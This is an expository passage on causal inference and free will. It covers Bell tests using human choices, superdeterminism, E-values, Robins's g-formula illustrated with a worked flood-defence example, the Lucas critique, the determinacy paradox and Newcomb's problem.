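The digits were not very random. The players typed zero 52% of the time and switched from one digit to the other 64% of the time, against 50% for a fair coin. Abellán and colleagues explain that this does not invalidate the test, because the digits can have patterns as long as they are unrelated to the hidden variables.

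Most of the experiments measured a quantity called S, which cannot exceed 2 if local hidden variables explain the results. The laboratories found values between about 2.3 and 2.8. Two laboratories also compared the results from human choices with those from a quantum random number generator. In Vienna, S was 2.639 with human choices and 2.643 with the generator. In Munich, it was 2.427 with human choices and 2.413 with the generator. Both differences are within the margin of error, so having a human chooser had no detectable effect.

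*Experimental test of measurement dependent local Bell inequality with human free will* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) reports the Shanghai experiment, which measured how strongly the settings would have to depend on the hidden variables, λ, for a local explanation to work. If people choose evenly and λ is unrelated to their choices, each of the four combinations of settings has a 25% chance whatever the value of λ. To explain the Shanghai results locally, some values of λ would have to give at least one combination a chance of about 10% or less, with a margin of error of five points. A defender of local hidden variables would therefore have to believe that those variables were strongly correlated with what people around the world were about to type.

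Abellán and colleagues go further and argue that human freedom closes the "freedom-of-choice loophole", the possibility that hidden variables influence the settings. Baas and Le Bihan object that this strategy is bound to succeed, because it assumes both that people are free and that their freedom guarantees independence. Adding more players supports neither assumption. The objection is a good one, and Abellán and colleagues themselves give a reason for it when they note that even completely free choices would fail the independence condition if they influenced the hidden variables. They also accept that no experiment can test the theory that the universe's initial conditions fixed the choices and the outcomes together.

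### The dispute over superdeterminism

That theory is called superdeterminism. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) describes it as a class of deterministic theories with local hidden variables in which statistical independence fails. Ordinary determinism implies that the past fixed both the polariser's angle and the photon's properties. Superdeterminism adds that the two are correlated.

Hossenfelder and Palmer (2019), in *Rethinking Superdeterminism*, defend superdeterminism and call free will "a red herring". If free will means doing what one wishes without being prevented, a correlation between settings and photons does not take it away. If it means the ability to have done otherwise, any deterministic theory puts it in doubt, and adding random events would not give people control over those events. They compare superdeterminism with the Pauli exclusion principle, which stops an experimenter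 from putting two electrons in the same state, yet nobody complains that it violates the experimenter's free will. Hossenfelder (2020), in *Superdeterminism*, adds that a correlation does not mean the hidden variables control the experimenter, who chooses settings exactly as in ordinary quantum mechanics.

Many of the critics agree that free will is irrelevant and worry instead about experiments in general. In 1976, Abner Shimony, Michael Horne and John Clauser pointed out that one can always imagine a past event that secretly controlled a supposedly random choice, and that anyone who takes this seriously must dismiss every experimental result. The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the example of an experiment in which mice develop cancer after exposure to cigarette smoke. It would show nothing about whether smoke causes cancer if the mice already prone to cancer somehow always ended up in the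 group that breathed the smoke.

Hossenfelder and Palmer reply that independence may hold for mice and fail for quantum particles, since classical physics does not describe the particles correctly. They also argue that this failure would be less strange than it sounds. Physicists could measure one batch of particles in January and another in February, using different settings, and find no difference between the batches. But they could not infer that February's particles would have given the same results as January's if measured with January's settings.

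Chen accepts that such a limited failure is logically consistent but asks what would confine it to particles. He also doubts that a simple law could produce it, because experimenters might pick their settings from the digits of π or the letters in Act V of *Hamlet*, and the law would have to match the right photons to the right settings every time. Baas and Le Bihan think that anyone who limits the failure must claim that a reliable randomiser cannot choose the settings in a Bell test, or that it becomes unreliable when it does. Waegell and McQueen disagree, arguing that the same coin tosses could be unrelated to patients' health but correlated with photons, and so could produce a fair drug trial and an unfair Bell test. They still think that superdeterminists need to explain why only the photons are affected.

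A correlation limited to such particles would not affect trials of drugs and subsidies. A correlation that could affect any lottery, whatever device ran it, would be compatible with every possible experimental result. Ruling it out is therefore a metaphysical commitment, but not one about agency, since a farmer who assigns fertiliser to plots of land by tossing a coin has to make it too.

Waegell and McQueen also challenge the view that superdeterminism has nothing to do with free will. Their argument uses compatibilism, the position that people can be free even if the past determines what they do. On the classical version, an experimenter could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she wanted to. In an ordinary deterministic world, she could have measured the same photons at a different angle. In some superdeterministic theories, she was not free to do this, because choosing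 another angle would have meant getting different photons. A newer version, which defines freedom by a person's abilities across a range of circumstances, leads to the same conclusion. But other compatibilists require only that an action come from desires the person endorses, and superdeterminism does not threaten that kind of freedom.

If this argument is right, a failure of independence can restrict freedom. But independence does not require freedom, as the π method shows. Waegell (2026), in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, argues instead that the behaviour of carefully checked random sampling procedures ultimately defines what it means for a setting to be free or independent.

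### How much dependence it would take

Doctors and economists who cannot run a lottery usually worry about ordinary confounders such as wealth or ambition. Like the Shanghai physicists, they can ask how strong the dependence would have to be to explain their result. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) relates the most common measure of this strength, the E-value, to the Cornfield inequality, which came out of the 1950s argument over whether a hidden trait made people both smoke and get lung cancer.

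Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the E-value in 2017. It uses risk ratios, which divide the risk of an outcome in one group by the risk in another. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both the choice and the outcome to explain away the whole observed association, after researchers have adjusted for the confounders they did measure. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1:

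E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, this is 2 + √2, or about 3.4.

*A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data* (2025) gives the limit on how much a confounder can distort a result, and the formula follows from that limit. A confounder that has a risk ratio of a with the choice and b with the outcome can multiply the observed risk ratio by at most ab/(a + b − 1). Setting a and b both equal to E, and the limit equal to RR, gives E²/(2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives the formula.

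Suppose that 40% of people who chose a training course find work, compared with 20% of those who did not, a risk ratio of 2. The course could still have no effect if everyone who took it was ambitious, 29% of the others were ambitious, and ambitious people found work 40% of the time while the rest did so 11.7% of the time. Ambition would then be 3.4 times as common among those who took the course and would make finding work 3.4 times as likely. A confounder with a weaker link to either the choice or finding work would need a stronger link to the other. If it were only 2.5 times as common among those who took the course, it would have to make finding work at least 6 times as likely.

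*Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) cites an early example in which formula-fed infants died of respiratory disease 3.9 times as often as breastfed ones. The E-value is about 7.3, and few confounders are that strong. Effects on whole populations are often much smaller. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) compares death rates in counties with different levels of an air pollutant. The ratio of death rates between 9 and 5 micrograms per cubic metre is 1.089, which gives an E-value of only 1.40.

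The paper calls its assumption of no further confounding "not verifiable", although a randomised experiment could in principle refute it. The E-value cannot show whether a strong enough confounder exists. To judge that, a reader has to consider whether some unmeasured difference in income or health care could be associated with both pollution and deaths by a ratio of 1.4.

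## Measuring the effect of a rule followed over time

Unlike a one-time subsidy to a town, a policy that runs for several years is a series of acts, and the early acts change the conditions that policymakers respond to later. An economist who has measured the effect of each act separately may therefore still not know the effect of the whole policy.

Suppose a town decides in each of two years whether to spend money on its flood defences or hold back. After the first year, its defences are good with probability 0.8 if it spent and 0.4 if it did not. Its chance of staying dry in the second year depends on the state of the defences and on whether it spends again:

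| Defences after year one | Spends in year two | Holds back in year two |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Bad | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first year's spending has no single effect, because its benefit depends on what the town will do next. If the town won't spend in year two, spending in year one raises the town's chance of staying dry from 0.34 to 0.58. If it will spend again regardless, the chance rises from 0.66 to 0.82. If it will spend only when the defences are bad, the chance rises only from 0.58 to 0.66, because the second year's spending would make up for much of the neglect in the first.

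### The g-formula

In the 1980s, the American statistician James Robins, who trained as a doctor, worked out how to evaluate such sequences. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace his interest to compensation cases in which he had to testify whether chemicals at work had probably caused a worker's illness or death. They explain his method using the example of HIV patients who may receive drugs at two times. Before the second decision, doctors measure each patient's CD4 count, a sign of how well the immune system is working. The count has the same role as the state of the flood defences.

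Write a₁ and a₂ for the two acts, l for the condition between them and y for the outcome. Robins's *g-formula* is:

P(y under a₁, a₂) = Σ P(l | a₁) × P(y | a₁, l, a₂)

The sum runs over every value of l. In words, take each condition that the first act might lead to, multiply its probability by the chance of the outcome given that condition and both acts, and add up the results. For the two simplest flood policies:

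always spend: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

never spend: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34

The effect of always spending, relative to never spending, is 0.48.

The "g" stands for generalised treatment regimes, which include rules that respond to what has happened so far. To evaluate one of these, replace a₂ with whatever act the rule prescribes in condition l. The town has eight possible policies, with these chances of staying dry:

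| Rule for year two | Spends in year one | Holds back in year one |
|---|---|---|
| Spend | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Spend only if defences are good | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Spend only if defences are bad | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Hold back | 0.58 | 0.34 |

The policy of always spending comes out best because the table leaves out the cost of the spending. Richardson and Rotnitzky note that in medicine the best policy for a drug is almost always responsive, since doctors have to stop the treatment if it becomes toxic.

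The formula is closely related to Pearl's do-operator. The probability of any complete history in the records is a product of four terms:

P(a₁) × P(l | a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁, l) × P(y | a₁, l, a₂)

Robins deletes the first and third terms, which describe how the towns chose their acts, much as Pearl deletes the equation for the variable he sets. The calculation then uses the two remaining terms, which describe how the defences and the floods respond, and nothing about the towns' motives or freedom.

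### Two ways to misread the records

An economist would have to estimate these probabilities from what towns actually did. Imagine records of 1,000 towns. In year one, each town tossed a coin to decide whether to spend. In year two, towns mostly spent where the need was greatest, with probability 0.2 if their defences were good and 0.8 if they were bad. If the numbers come out exactly as expected, the records are:

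| Year one | Defences | Spent in year two | Of these, dry | Held back in year two | Of these, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent | Good | 80 | 72 | 320 | 224 |
| Spent | Bad | 80 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Held back | Good | 40 | 36 | 160 | 112 |
| Held back | Bad | 240 | 120 | 60 | 6 |

Directly comparing the towns that spent twice with those that never spent gives only a third of the true effect. Of the 160 towns that spent twice, 112 (0.70) stayed dry, compared with 118 of the 220 that never spent (0.54), a difference of 0.16.

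This comparison is misleading because towns' spending choices in year two depended on the state of their defences. Of the towns that spent in year one, 80% had good defences afterwards, but most of those then stopped spending, so only half of the towns that spent twice had good defences. Of the towns that didn't spend in year one, most of those with bad defences started spending in year two. The towns that never spent were therefore mostly those lucky enough to have good defences already (73%).

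Comparing towns whose defences were in the same state removes the confounding in year two, but it also removes the main benefit of spending in year one, which was to make good defences more likely. Among towns with good defences, the difference between spending twice and never spending is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Among towns with bad defences, it is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Both figures are therefore too low, and so is any average of them.

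The state of the defences results from the first act and confounds the effect of the second. The g-formula accounts for both by comparing towns in the same state to estimate the second act's effect, then weighting each state by how often the first act leads to it.

*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernán and Brumback, 2000) reaches the same goal by weighting each town by the inverse of the probability of the act it took. Of the towns that spent twice, the 80 with good defences had a 0.2 chance of spending in year two, so each counts as five towns, for a total of 400. The 80 with bad defences had a 0.8 chance, so each counts as 1.25 towns, for a total of 100. In the weighted group, 80% of towns have good defences, as they should, and the chance of staying dry is 0.82.

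Holding the intermediate condition fixed can also make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose some towns stand on high ground, which preserves their defences and keeps them dry, but nobody recorded which towns these are. A town that neglected its defences and still has good ones is especially likely to be on high ground. Among towns with good defences, those that neglected them in year one would then look safer than those that spent money on them, even if the spending did no harm. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe the same problem in studies of smoking that adjust for emphysema, a lung disease that smoking causes. The g-formula still gives the right answer in such cases, provided the hidden factor influenced the acts only through the recorded conditions, if at all.

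Robins first encountered the problem in data on factory workers. Workers who leave a job are no longer exposed to its chemicals, and people in poor health are more likely to leave, so those with the longest exposure are often the healthiest. In his 1986 paper, *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, he reanalysed the deaths of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic. He found that arsenic increased deaths from lung cancer and from all causes combined, an effect that the standard methods missed.

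### What the formula assumes

The g-formula gives a policy's causal effect only under three conditions.

- *Consistency.* If a town happened to do what the policy prescribes, its realised outcome is the one it would have had under the policy.
- *No unmeasured confounding at each step.* Among towns with the same recorded history, the next choice is statistically independent of the outcomes they would have under the policy.
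- *Positivity.* In every situation that could arise under the policy, some towns took the act that the policy prescribes.

*Incremental causal effects* (2021) explains the second condition as meaning that the treatment is as good as random within each group of cases that share a history. According to *gfoRmula* (2019), which describes software for the method, researchers can expect this to hold in an experiment that randomises the treatment at every step, even if the odds depend on what has happened so far. The flood records fit this description, with odds of 0.2 and 0.8. The condition would fail if councils had also looked at river forecasts that nobody recorded.

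The condition is sometimes easier to meet than it looks. Richardson and Rotnitzky recount Robins's example of rubber workers and formaldehyde, which irritates the eyes. Newly hired workers who believed their eyes were sensitive could choose a job without exposure, and sensitive workers were also more likely to quit, so their choice was related to who stayed in the job. The g-formula would still give the correct effect of exposure on survival, because sensitive eyes have nothing to do with the risk of lung cancer and the workers had no such choice later.

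Positivity is the easiest of the three to check, because a researcher can count the cases. If no town with good defences had ever spent in year two, the figure of 0.9 would be missing, and nobody could evaluate "always spend" without guessing it. The economist could still evaluate "spend in year one, then only if the defences are bad". *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* (2021) points out that policies defined in terms of what people already do can avoid this problem, and that some always do. One such policy doubles every town's odds of spending. A town with a one-in-five chance of spending would then have a one-in-three chance, and a town that was certain to hold back would still hold back, so the economist would never need the missing figure. But this measures the effect of a modest change in current practice, and the council may have wanted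 to know the effect of always spending.

Positivity requires only that towns in the same recorded situation did different things. This is weaker than the claim that a town could have done otherwise, because it can hold even in a deterministic world. The digits of π, for example, are fixed, but the first 1 after the decimal point is followed by a 4 and the second by a 5.

The formula also assumes that the probabilities would stay the same once the policy was in force. This might be false if people built more houses by the river because they knew the town would always spend.

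Real studies usually involve many measurements at many times, so researchers have to model the probabilities rather than count cases. Robins discovered that when a treatment has no effect, the usual simple models for the two terms often cannot both be right, so an analyst using them in a large enough trial would almost certainly find an effect that does not exist. More flexible models are one response. *Doubly-robust causal inference for multi-valued treatment regimes with recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses neural networks designed for sequences, but its results still depend on consistency and on the absence of unmeasured confounding. A better model helps an economist estimate the probabilities from the data, but it can't recover a forecast that nobody recorded.

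### The choice of reference policy

The effect of 0.48 is relative to never spending. Other reference policies give other answers:

| Reference policy | Chance of staying dry | Effect of "always spend" |
|---|---|---|
| Never spend | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Spend in year one only | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Spend in year two only | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| What the 1,000 towns did | 0.61 | 0.21 |

All four effects are correct. A treasurer deciding whether to change current practice needs the last one, while a campaigner who says that spending saved the region from disaster probably means the first. They could argue about how much good the policy does without disagreeing about any fact.

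Doing nothing has consequences too, so always using it as the reference does not settle the matter. If a town never spends, its defences decay, and they have a 60% chance of being bad after one year. Corcoll and Vicente (2020) met this problem in *Disentangling Causal Effects for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, when they built a program to learn which changes in a simulated world it had caused. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a program learns a policy by trial and error. Standing still while an enemy approaches affects whether the program's character survives, so they could not treat standing still as having no effect.

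Their solution was to compare the result of each act with the most common result across all the acts available:

effect of an act = change that follows the act − most common change across all acts

When a character stands still and dies, this method attributes the death to standing still if nearly every move would have let the character escape. If the enemy would have caught the character after almost any move, the method attributes the death to the enemy. This works well in a game with a fixed list of moves, but it is harder to apply to a government because the answer depends on how one counts the options. Listing "raise taxes by 1%", "by 2%" and "by 3%" as separate acts could change which result is the most common.

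Another standard reference, already used in reinforcement learning, is the average result of continuing the current policy. An act's *advantage* is its expected result minus this average. For example, a town with bad defences in year two has a 0.42 chance of staying dry under the recorded practice, which is to spend 80% of the time. Spending raises the chance to 0.5, so its advantage is 0.08. Its effect is 0.4 when compared with holding back, although neither reference is more neutral than the other.

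### Whether the act is defined well enough

Of the three conditions, consistency has caused the most philosophical argument. In 2008, the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that studies of obesity and death rates violate it. Such studies compare people by body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. A person could reach an index of 20 through exercise, diet or surgery, and each might affect lifespan differently. So there may be no single answer to what would have happened to someone at an index of 20. Hernán and Taubman concluded that researchers should specify the intervention they have in mind. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* finds versions of this requirement in Holland's and Woodward's work too.

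Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replied that they had confused a state with the means of bringing it about. In his models, consistency is a theorem. If someone's weight was in fact x, setting it to x changes nothing, so the outcome must be the one that occurred. His do-operator changes only obesity, so the side effects of exercise and surgery do not count as effects of obesity.

Pearl's best example is tyre pressure. Nobody can change it without changing the tyre's volume, its temperature or the amount of air in it, yet drivers sensibly talk about how it affects the ride. He also argues that knowing the effects of such variables is useful for policy. A government can ban cigarette advertising, but it cannot simply make people stop smoking. The effect of smoking on cancer is still worth knowing, because it is a stable biological fact that helps predict the results of many measures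 in many countries. If smoking had no effect on cancer, there would be no point in taxing cigarettes to prevent it.

Other critics think Hernán's requirement would exclude too much. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that high blood pressure and inherited mutations such as BRCA1, which raises the risk of breast cancer, would no longer count as causes, although epidemiology has studied such causes with great success.

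The philosopher Nancy Cartwright pointed out that people who evaluate a policy usually want to know what would happen if someone actually carried it out, including the side effects. Pearl accepts this as a legitimate question and says his methods can answer it if the model includes the side effects.

Hernán and Cartwright have the stronger argument when it comes to measuring a policy's effect, because the means of carrying out a policy are part of it. Suppose that half of the towns that spent in year one built walls, which gave them good defences 90% of the time, and the other half dredged the river, which did so 70% of the time. The average is 0.8, as before. If a new policy kept the same mix, "always spend" would still give 0.82. If it required every town to build walls in year one, the figure would be 0.86, and if it required them all to dredge, 0.78. The economist can solve the problem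 by recording what the towns spent the money on.

Pearl's version is useful when someone proposes a new means of reducing weight, such as an untried drug. Evidence can also bear on it. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a suggestion by Yanovski and colleagues that researchers randomly assign people to several treatments that reduce weight in different ways. If health improved by a similar amount under all of them, the weight loss itself would probably be responsible. If the results differed, a single figure for the effect of weight would depend much more on the researcher's model.

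### Immediate and delayed impact

Some of the benefit of always spending comes at once, from the second year's work, and some comes later, through the better defences that the first year's work left behind. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, give a method for separating the two. They compare the policy with a baseline that never treats anyone, and with an imaginary hybrid. Under the hybrid, conditions develop as they would under the real policy, but the gain at each step is what it would have been without treatment at that step. The total then splits into three parts:

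total = (policy − hybrid) + (hybrid − baseline) + baseline

Lear and Zhang call these parts the direct impact, the delayed impact and the "spurious effect", which is due to the environment alone. In the flood example, the hybrid is a town that has the defences of an early spender but holds back in year two, with a 0.58 chance of staying dry. The split is:

0.82 = 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.34

The last part is simply the chance of staying dry under "never spend", so it inherits the problem with treating "do nothing" as neutral.

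The split between immediate and delayed impact also depends on the order of the comparison. An economist could start with a town that never spends and add the second year's spending first, which raises its chance from 0.34 to 0.66. Adding the first year's spending then raises it to 0.82. In this order, the immediate part is 0.32 and the delayed part is 0.16. The total effect is 0.48 in either order, but the split differs because spending in year two does more good when the defences are bad.

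Researchers could measure the hybrid even though it is imaginary. In the flood example, they would only need some towns to spend in year one but not in year two. With more steps, they could follow the policy up to a given step, withhold the treatment once, record the gain, and repeat this for each step. The hybrid is therefore easier to test than the direct effect of job training described earlier, which would require a trained person to keep the confidence of an untrained one.

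Lear and Zhang apply the method to a simulated bank that lends to two groups of people, one of which starts with an advantage. Credit scores change in response to loans, and they also drift for unrelated reasons. The researchers trained lending policies to reduce the gap between the groups' gains, and found that training changed the immediate part of the gap more than the delayed part. A real bank would find it harder to separate the two parts, because it would have to estimate how scores respond to loans instead of reading this from a simulator.

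### What records of behaviour leave open

The flood records were enough to find the best of the eight policies because nothing hidden influenced both the spending and the flooding. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) shows what can happen when something does, using the example of a shop manager who checks each day whether the stockroom is full and decides whether to order more goods. The shop then either makes a profit that day or does not.

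In the model, a hidden factor determines which decision would be profitable and always leads the manager to make the other one. Random price changes reverse the result on 10% of days, so the manager makes a profit only on those days. In the records, the profit rate is 10% whether the stockroom was full or empty and whether or not the manager ordered. Someone studying the records might conclude that ordering doesn't affect profit.

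But on 90% of days, the hidden factor happens to favour ordering when the stockroom is full and not ordering when it is empty. A program that always followed this odd rule would make a profit on 82% of days:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Bareinboim and colleagues then describe a second shop, where profit depends only on luck and comes on 10% of days under any rule. The two shops produce identical records, so more years of data would not distinguish them. Yet the best rule raises profits eightfold in the first shop and has no effect in the second.

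Reinforcement learning usually assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Both shops satisfy this assumption, so it isn't enough to determine which rule is best. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any environment with this structure, there is another that would produce the same records but respond differently to a new policy. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know something about how the manager made decisions, such as that no hidden factor affected both the orders and the profits. Alternatively, the shop could try the new rule for a few weeks and see whether it made a profit on most days or on about one day in ten.

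## When the policy-maker's choice is itself determined

The flood calculations relied on people behaving under a new rule as they had under the old one, for example when deciding where to build. Government policies often raise a further difficulty because they are *endogenous*, meaning that the system a policy is supposed to change also produces the policy. For example, inflation leads a central bank to raise interest rates, lenders know how the bank tends to react, and the bank knows this. That makes it less clear what it means to ask what would happen if the bank chose differently.

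### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the usual way of testing economic policies. Economists estimated equations from past data, put in different tax or interest rates, and compared the results. Lucas pointed out that these equations summarise the decisions of people who look ahead, and that the best decision depends on what they expect the government to do. A new rule changes their expectations and therefore the equations. He wrote the economy's next state as:

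next state = F(y, x, θ(λ), ε)

Here y is the present state, x is the government's act, ε is chance, λ describes the government's rule and θ describes how people behave. Changing λ changes both the government's acts and how people respond to any given act.

One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. A government that wants to fight a slump offers the credit for a limited time so that firms will bring their purchases forward. Yet a leading study by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson treated every tax change as permanent. Suppose a machine costs $100 and the credit is 10%. Lucas's figures for interest and wear are 14% and 15% a year. The cost of using the machine for a year is its price plus interest, minus the expected value of the remaining 85% of it at next year's price:

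| What firms expect | Cost without the credit | Cost with the credit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credit that, once introduced, is permanent | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| A one-year credit about every six years | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| A credit every other year | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

A permanent credit also lowers what a used machine is worth, which cancels most of the benefit. With a temporary credit, firms can pay $90 for a machine that will be worth the full price next year, apart from wear. In Lucas's model, investment responds in proportion to the saving, so the temporary credits have about 4.5 and 7 times the effect of the permanent one. He meant these as rough estimates, since he assumed that firms adjust fully within a year.

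The Lucas critique does not depend on whether legislators have free will. It challenges the assumption that people respond to a policy action in the same way under every policy rule, which evidence can support or undermine. Lucas thought economists might learn how behaviour depends on the rule by studying past rule changes that people had understood. He saw no way to forecast the response to unannounced decisions that followed no pattern, and concluded that governments must take citizens "into their confidence".

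### If people also foresee changes of rule

People who can predict what a government will do under one rule may also expect the rule to change. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Economic Policy*, Wallace and Sargent (1974, journal publication 1976) saw that this created a problem for economists who give advice. If people know the process that changes the rule, a complete model has to include that process, and the policy-maker has nothing left to decide. Grossman (1984), in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, quotes their worry that this amounts to "ruling out freedom for the policymaker".

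In 1982, Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon used this point against Lucas and Sargent. Lucas and Sargent recommended estimating people's underlying preferences and constraints, then working out how the same people would behave under a different rule. But this meant studying a change of rule while assuming that people ignored the possibility of one. Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon instead proposed a model in which people know which rules are possible and how likely each is to replace another. Sargent accepted that his method contained a contradiction but continued to defend it, because he thought the fuller models left no room for recommending policies.

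Grossman's own model shows what happens to causal effects in such a world. His example is the number of engineering students, which depends on the cost of studying, called the fee here:

graduates next year = a₀ + a₁ × (fee expected next year) − a₂ × (fee this year) + noise

A high fee this year puts students off. A high fee expected next year makes some of them enrol now instead, though this influence is weaker, so a₁ is smaller than a₂. Let a₂ = 1 and a₁ = 0.6, with fees in thousands of dollars and graduates in thousands. The effect of a fee that is $1,000 higher then depends on what students expect:

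- *A one-off rise.* Students expect the normal fee to return next year. The number of graduates falls by a₂, or 1,000.
- *A permanently different rule.* The fee has always been $1,000 higher, and students expect it to stay there. The number of graduates is lower by a₂ − a₁ = 0.4, or 400 each year.
- *A partly persistent change of rule.* The government's normal fee drifts over time, and students expect half of any change to last until next year. The number falls by a₂ − 0.5 × a₁ = 0.7, or 700.

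All three figures are causal effects of "the policy", and they differ because they are answers to different questions. Grossman calls the figure of 400 a counterfactual, because it comes from comparing two histories in which the rule never changes. He calls the other two forecasts. In his view, Lucas and Sargent went wrong by using the counterfactual figure to predict the results of a change. That prediction would be correct only if students expected the whole change to last.

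An economist who ignores these differences may get a number that is not the answer to any of the questions. If one-off changes and drifts in the normal fee contribute equally to the variation in the records, a simple regression of graduates on fees shows 850 fewer graduates for each $1,000 increase. But an economist who can observe the normal fee separately would estimate a₂ as 1, the persistence of changes as 0.5, and the product of a₁ and that persistence as 0.3. Dividing 0.3 by 0.5 gives a₁ = 0.6, which lets her calculate the effect of a permanent rule. If the normal fee had never changed, she could estimate only a₂ from the records and would have to get a₁ from theory.

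In these equations, the government's fees come from a fixed process plus chance, and nobody in the model is free to choose otherwise. The three effects are still well defined. An adviser might need the freedom that Wallace and Sargent found missing, but calculating the effect of a fee on enrolment does not require it.

Grossman then explains the fees by giving the government a target number of engineers, which might depend on its plans for new weapons. To get 400 more engineers every year, the government has to lower the fee by $1,000 permanently, but a one-year cut of $400 is enough to get 400 more once. Anyone who knows the target can predict the number of graduates, apart from noise, without looking at the fees. The fees still matter because students respond to what they have to pay, not to the defence plans. But the model limits which counterfactuals make sense, because the fee's persistence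 comes from the persistence of the weapons plans. An economist who asks about a more persistent fee must also ask what would have made the government want it.

### The determinacy paradox

In 1984, the economists Jagdish Bhagwati, Richard Brecher and T. N. Srinivasan described the adviser's difficulty as the *determinacy paradox*. If the self-interest of voters and politicians already determines what a government will do, recommending a better policy seems pointless. In *Will Free Trade with Political Science Put Normative Economists Out of Work?*, O'Flaherty and Bhagwati (1997) compare giving such advice to telling the San Andreas fault to be quiet.

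Their main example is a theory of budget deficits by Guido Tabellini and Alberto Alesina. In this theory, a majority of voters borrows to pay for what it wants now because a future majority with different tastes may have to repay the debt. Before learning which side they will be on, all voters would prefer a balanced-budget rule, but once they know, the majority always wants to borrow too much. An economist who accepts this theory can work out what a balanced-budget rule would do, but she cannot expect her recommendation to persuade the majority to adopt it.

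O'Flaherty and Bhagwati distinguish this from the Lucas critique, which explains why certain advice would turn out to be wrong if a government took it. The paradox is that the government would never take it. It therefore threatens the usefulness of measuring a policy's effect more than the measurement itself. They consider four ways of escaping it and reject them all:

- *Ignoring political science.* Economists could go back to treating governments as puppets that wait for instructions. But economists had known since at least 1959 that higher rush-hour tolls on the Hudson River crossings could make people around New York much better off, and they still had little idea why nobody had introduced them.
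- *Advising on constitutions.* Economists could leave everyday politics alone and help to design its rules. But the people who write constitutions have interests too. New Jersey's constitution has a section on bingo games for senior citizens.
- *Relying on multiple equilibria.* Some models allow several stable outcomes, and economists often suggest that a government could pick the best one. But a model in which a couple might end up at either the ballet or the football has simply left out whatever decides where they go.
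- *Being modest.* Economists could say that their models are too small to explain everything. But the deficit theory is a small model, and it still leaves the government nothing to choose.

The reply about multiple equilibria also applies to commitment (d). A model that permits two outcomes may simply be incomplete, so it does not show that two futures are physically possible.

O'Flaherty and Bhagwati base their own answer on an everyday example. A social scientist with a very good model of their university department could predict what they will have for breakfast, but they don't have access to the prediction, so they still have to decide. They cite the philosopher Isaac Levi, who argued that people cannot predict their own decisions before making them, because if they could, they would already have decided. Someone who is deliberating should therefore treat her own choice as exogenous,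 meaning that it comes from outside the model. The same goes for giving and taking advice, even though the social scientist could predict both.

Levi drew the more radical conclusion that people fail to predict their own decisions only because they aren't sure they will choose rationally, and that they therefore can't assume rationality when predicting others. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati tentatively disagree, arguing that a person can be confident she will make the best choice before she has considered everything that bears on it.

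This is a good answer for the person deliberating, but it does not help anyone estimate effects from past choices. The official who gave the subsidy to the two struggling towns could properly treat her decision as open while she was making it. Her choice still depended on the towns' prospects, and an economist who treated it as statistically independent of them would misestimate the subsidy's effect.

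Whether advice does any good is a causal question. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati think advice is sensible when, according to a good model, different advice would lead to better or worse outcomes. The adviser usually has to know something the other person doesn't and want roughly the same things. Both conditions hold when a friend asks for directions, but a hostile autocrat doesn't share the adviser's goals. They suggest that economists will often do better to advise citizens, whose opinions can change what governments do.

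### Newcomb's problem

The breakfast argument assumes that the deliberator does not know the prediction and that nothing else depends on it. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati mention a case where a great deal does depend on it, Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being whose predictions about people have almost never been wrong leaves two boxes, a transparent one holding $100 and a sealed one. The chooser may take both boxes or only the sealed one. The being put $1 million in the sealed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both.

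Some people argue for taking both boxes because the contents are already fixed, so the second box always adds $100. Others argue for taking only the sealed box because people who do so nearly always leave with a million. If the predictions are right 99% of the time, the averages are:

sealed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $100 = $10,100

"Effect of the choice" could refer to either of two comparisons. The first is between acts after the being has filled the boxes, when taking both brings in $100 more than taking one. The second is between dispositions, or policies, that a person might have had before the prediction. If someone could have made her reliably choose one box, and the being had responded as it does to everyone else, she would have gained $979,900 on average. Her disposition influences both the prediction and her act, so it confounds the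 effect of the act, as air pressure confounds the link between a barometer and a storm.

Philosophers still disagree about which option is rational, but we can work out either effect without settling that. A researcher could check the $100 figure by watching many people play, since a 99% success rate means that some people take both boxes and find the million. If the predictor were perfect, nobody would do so and positivity would fail, so the figure would depend on knowing that the choice doesn't change the boxes' contents.

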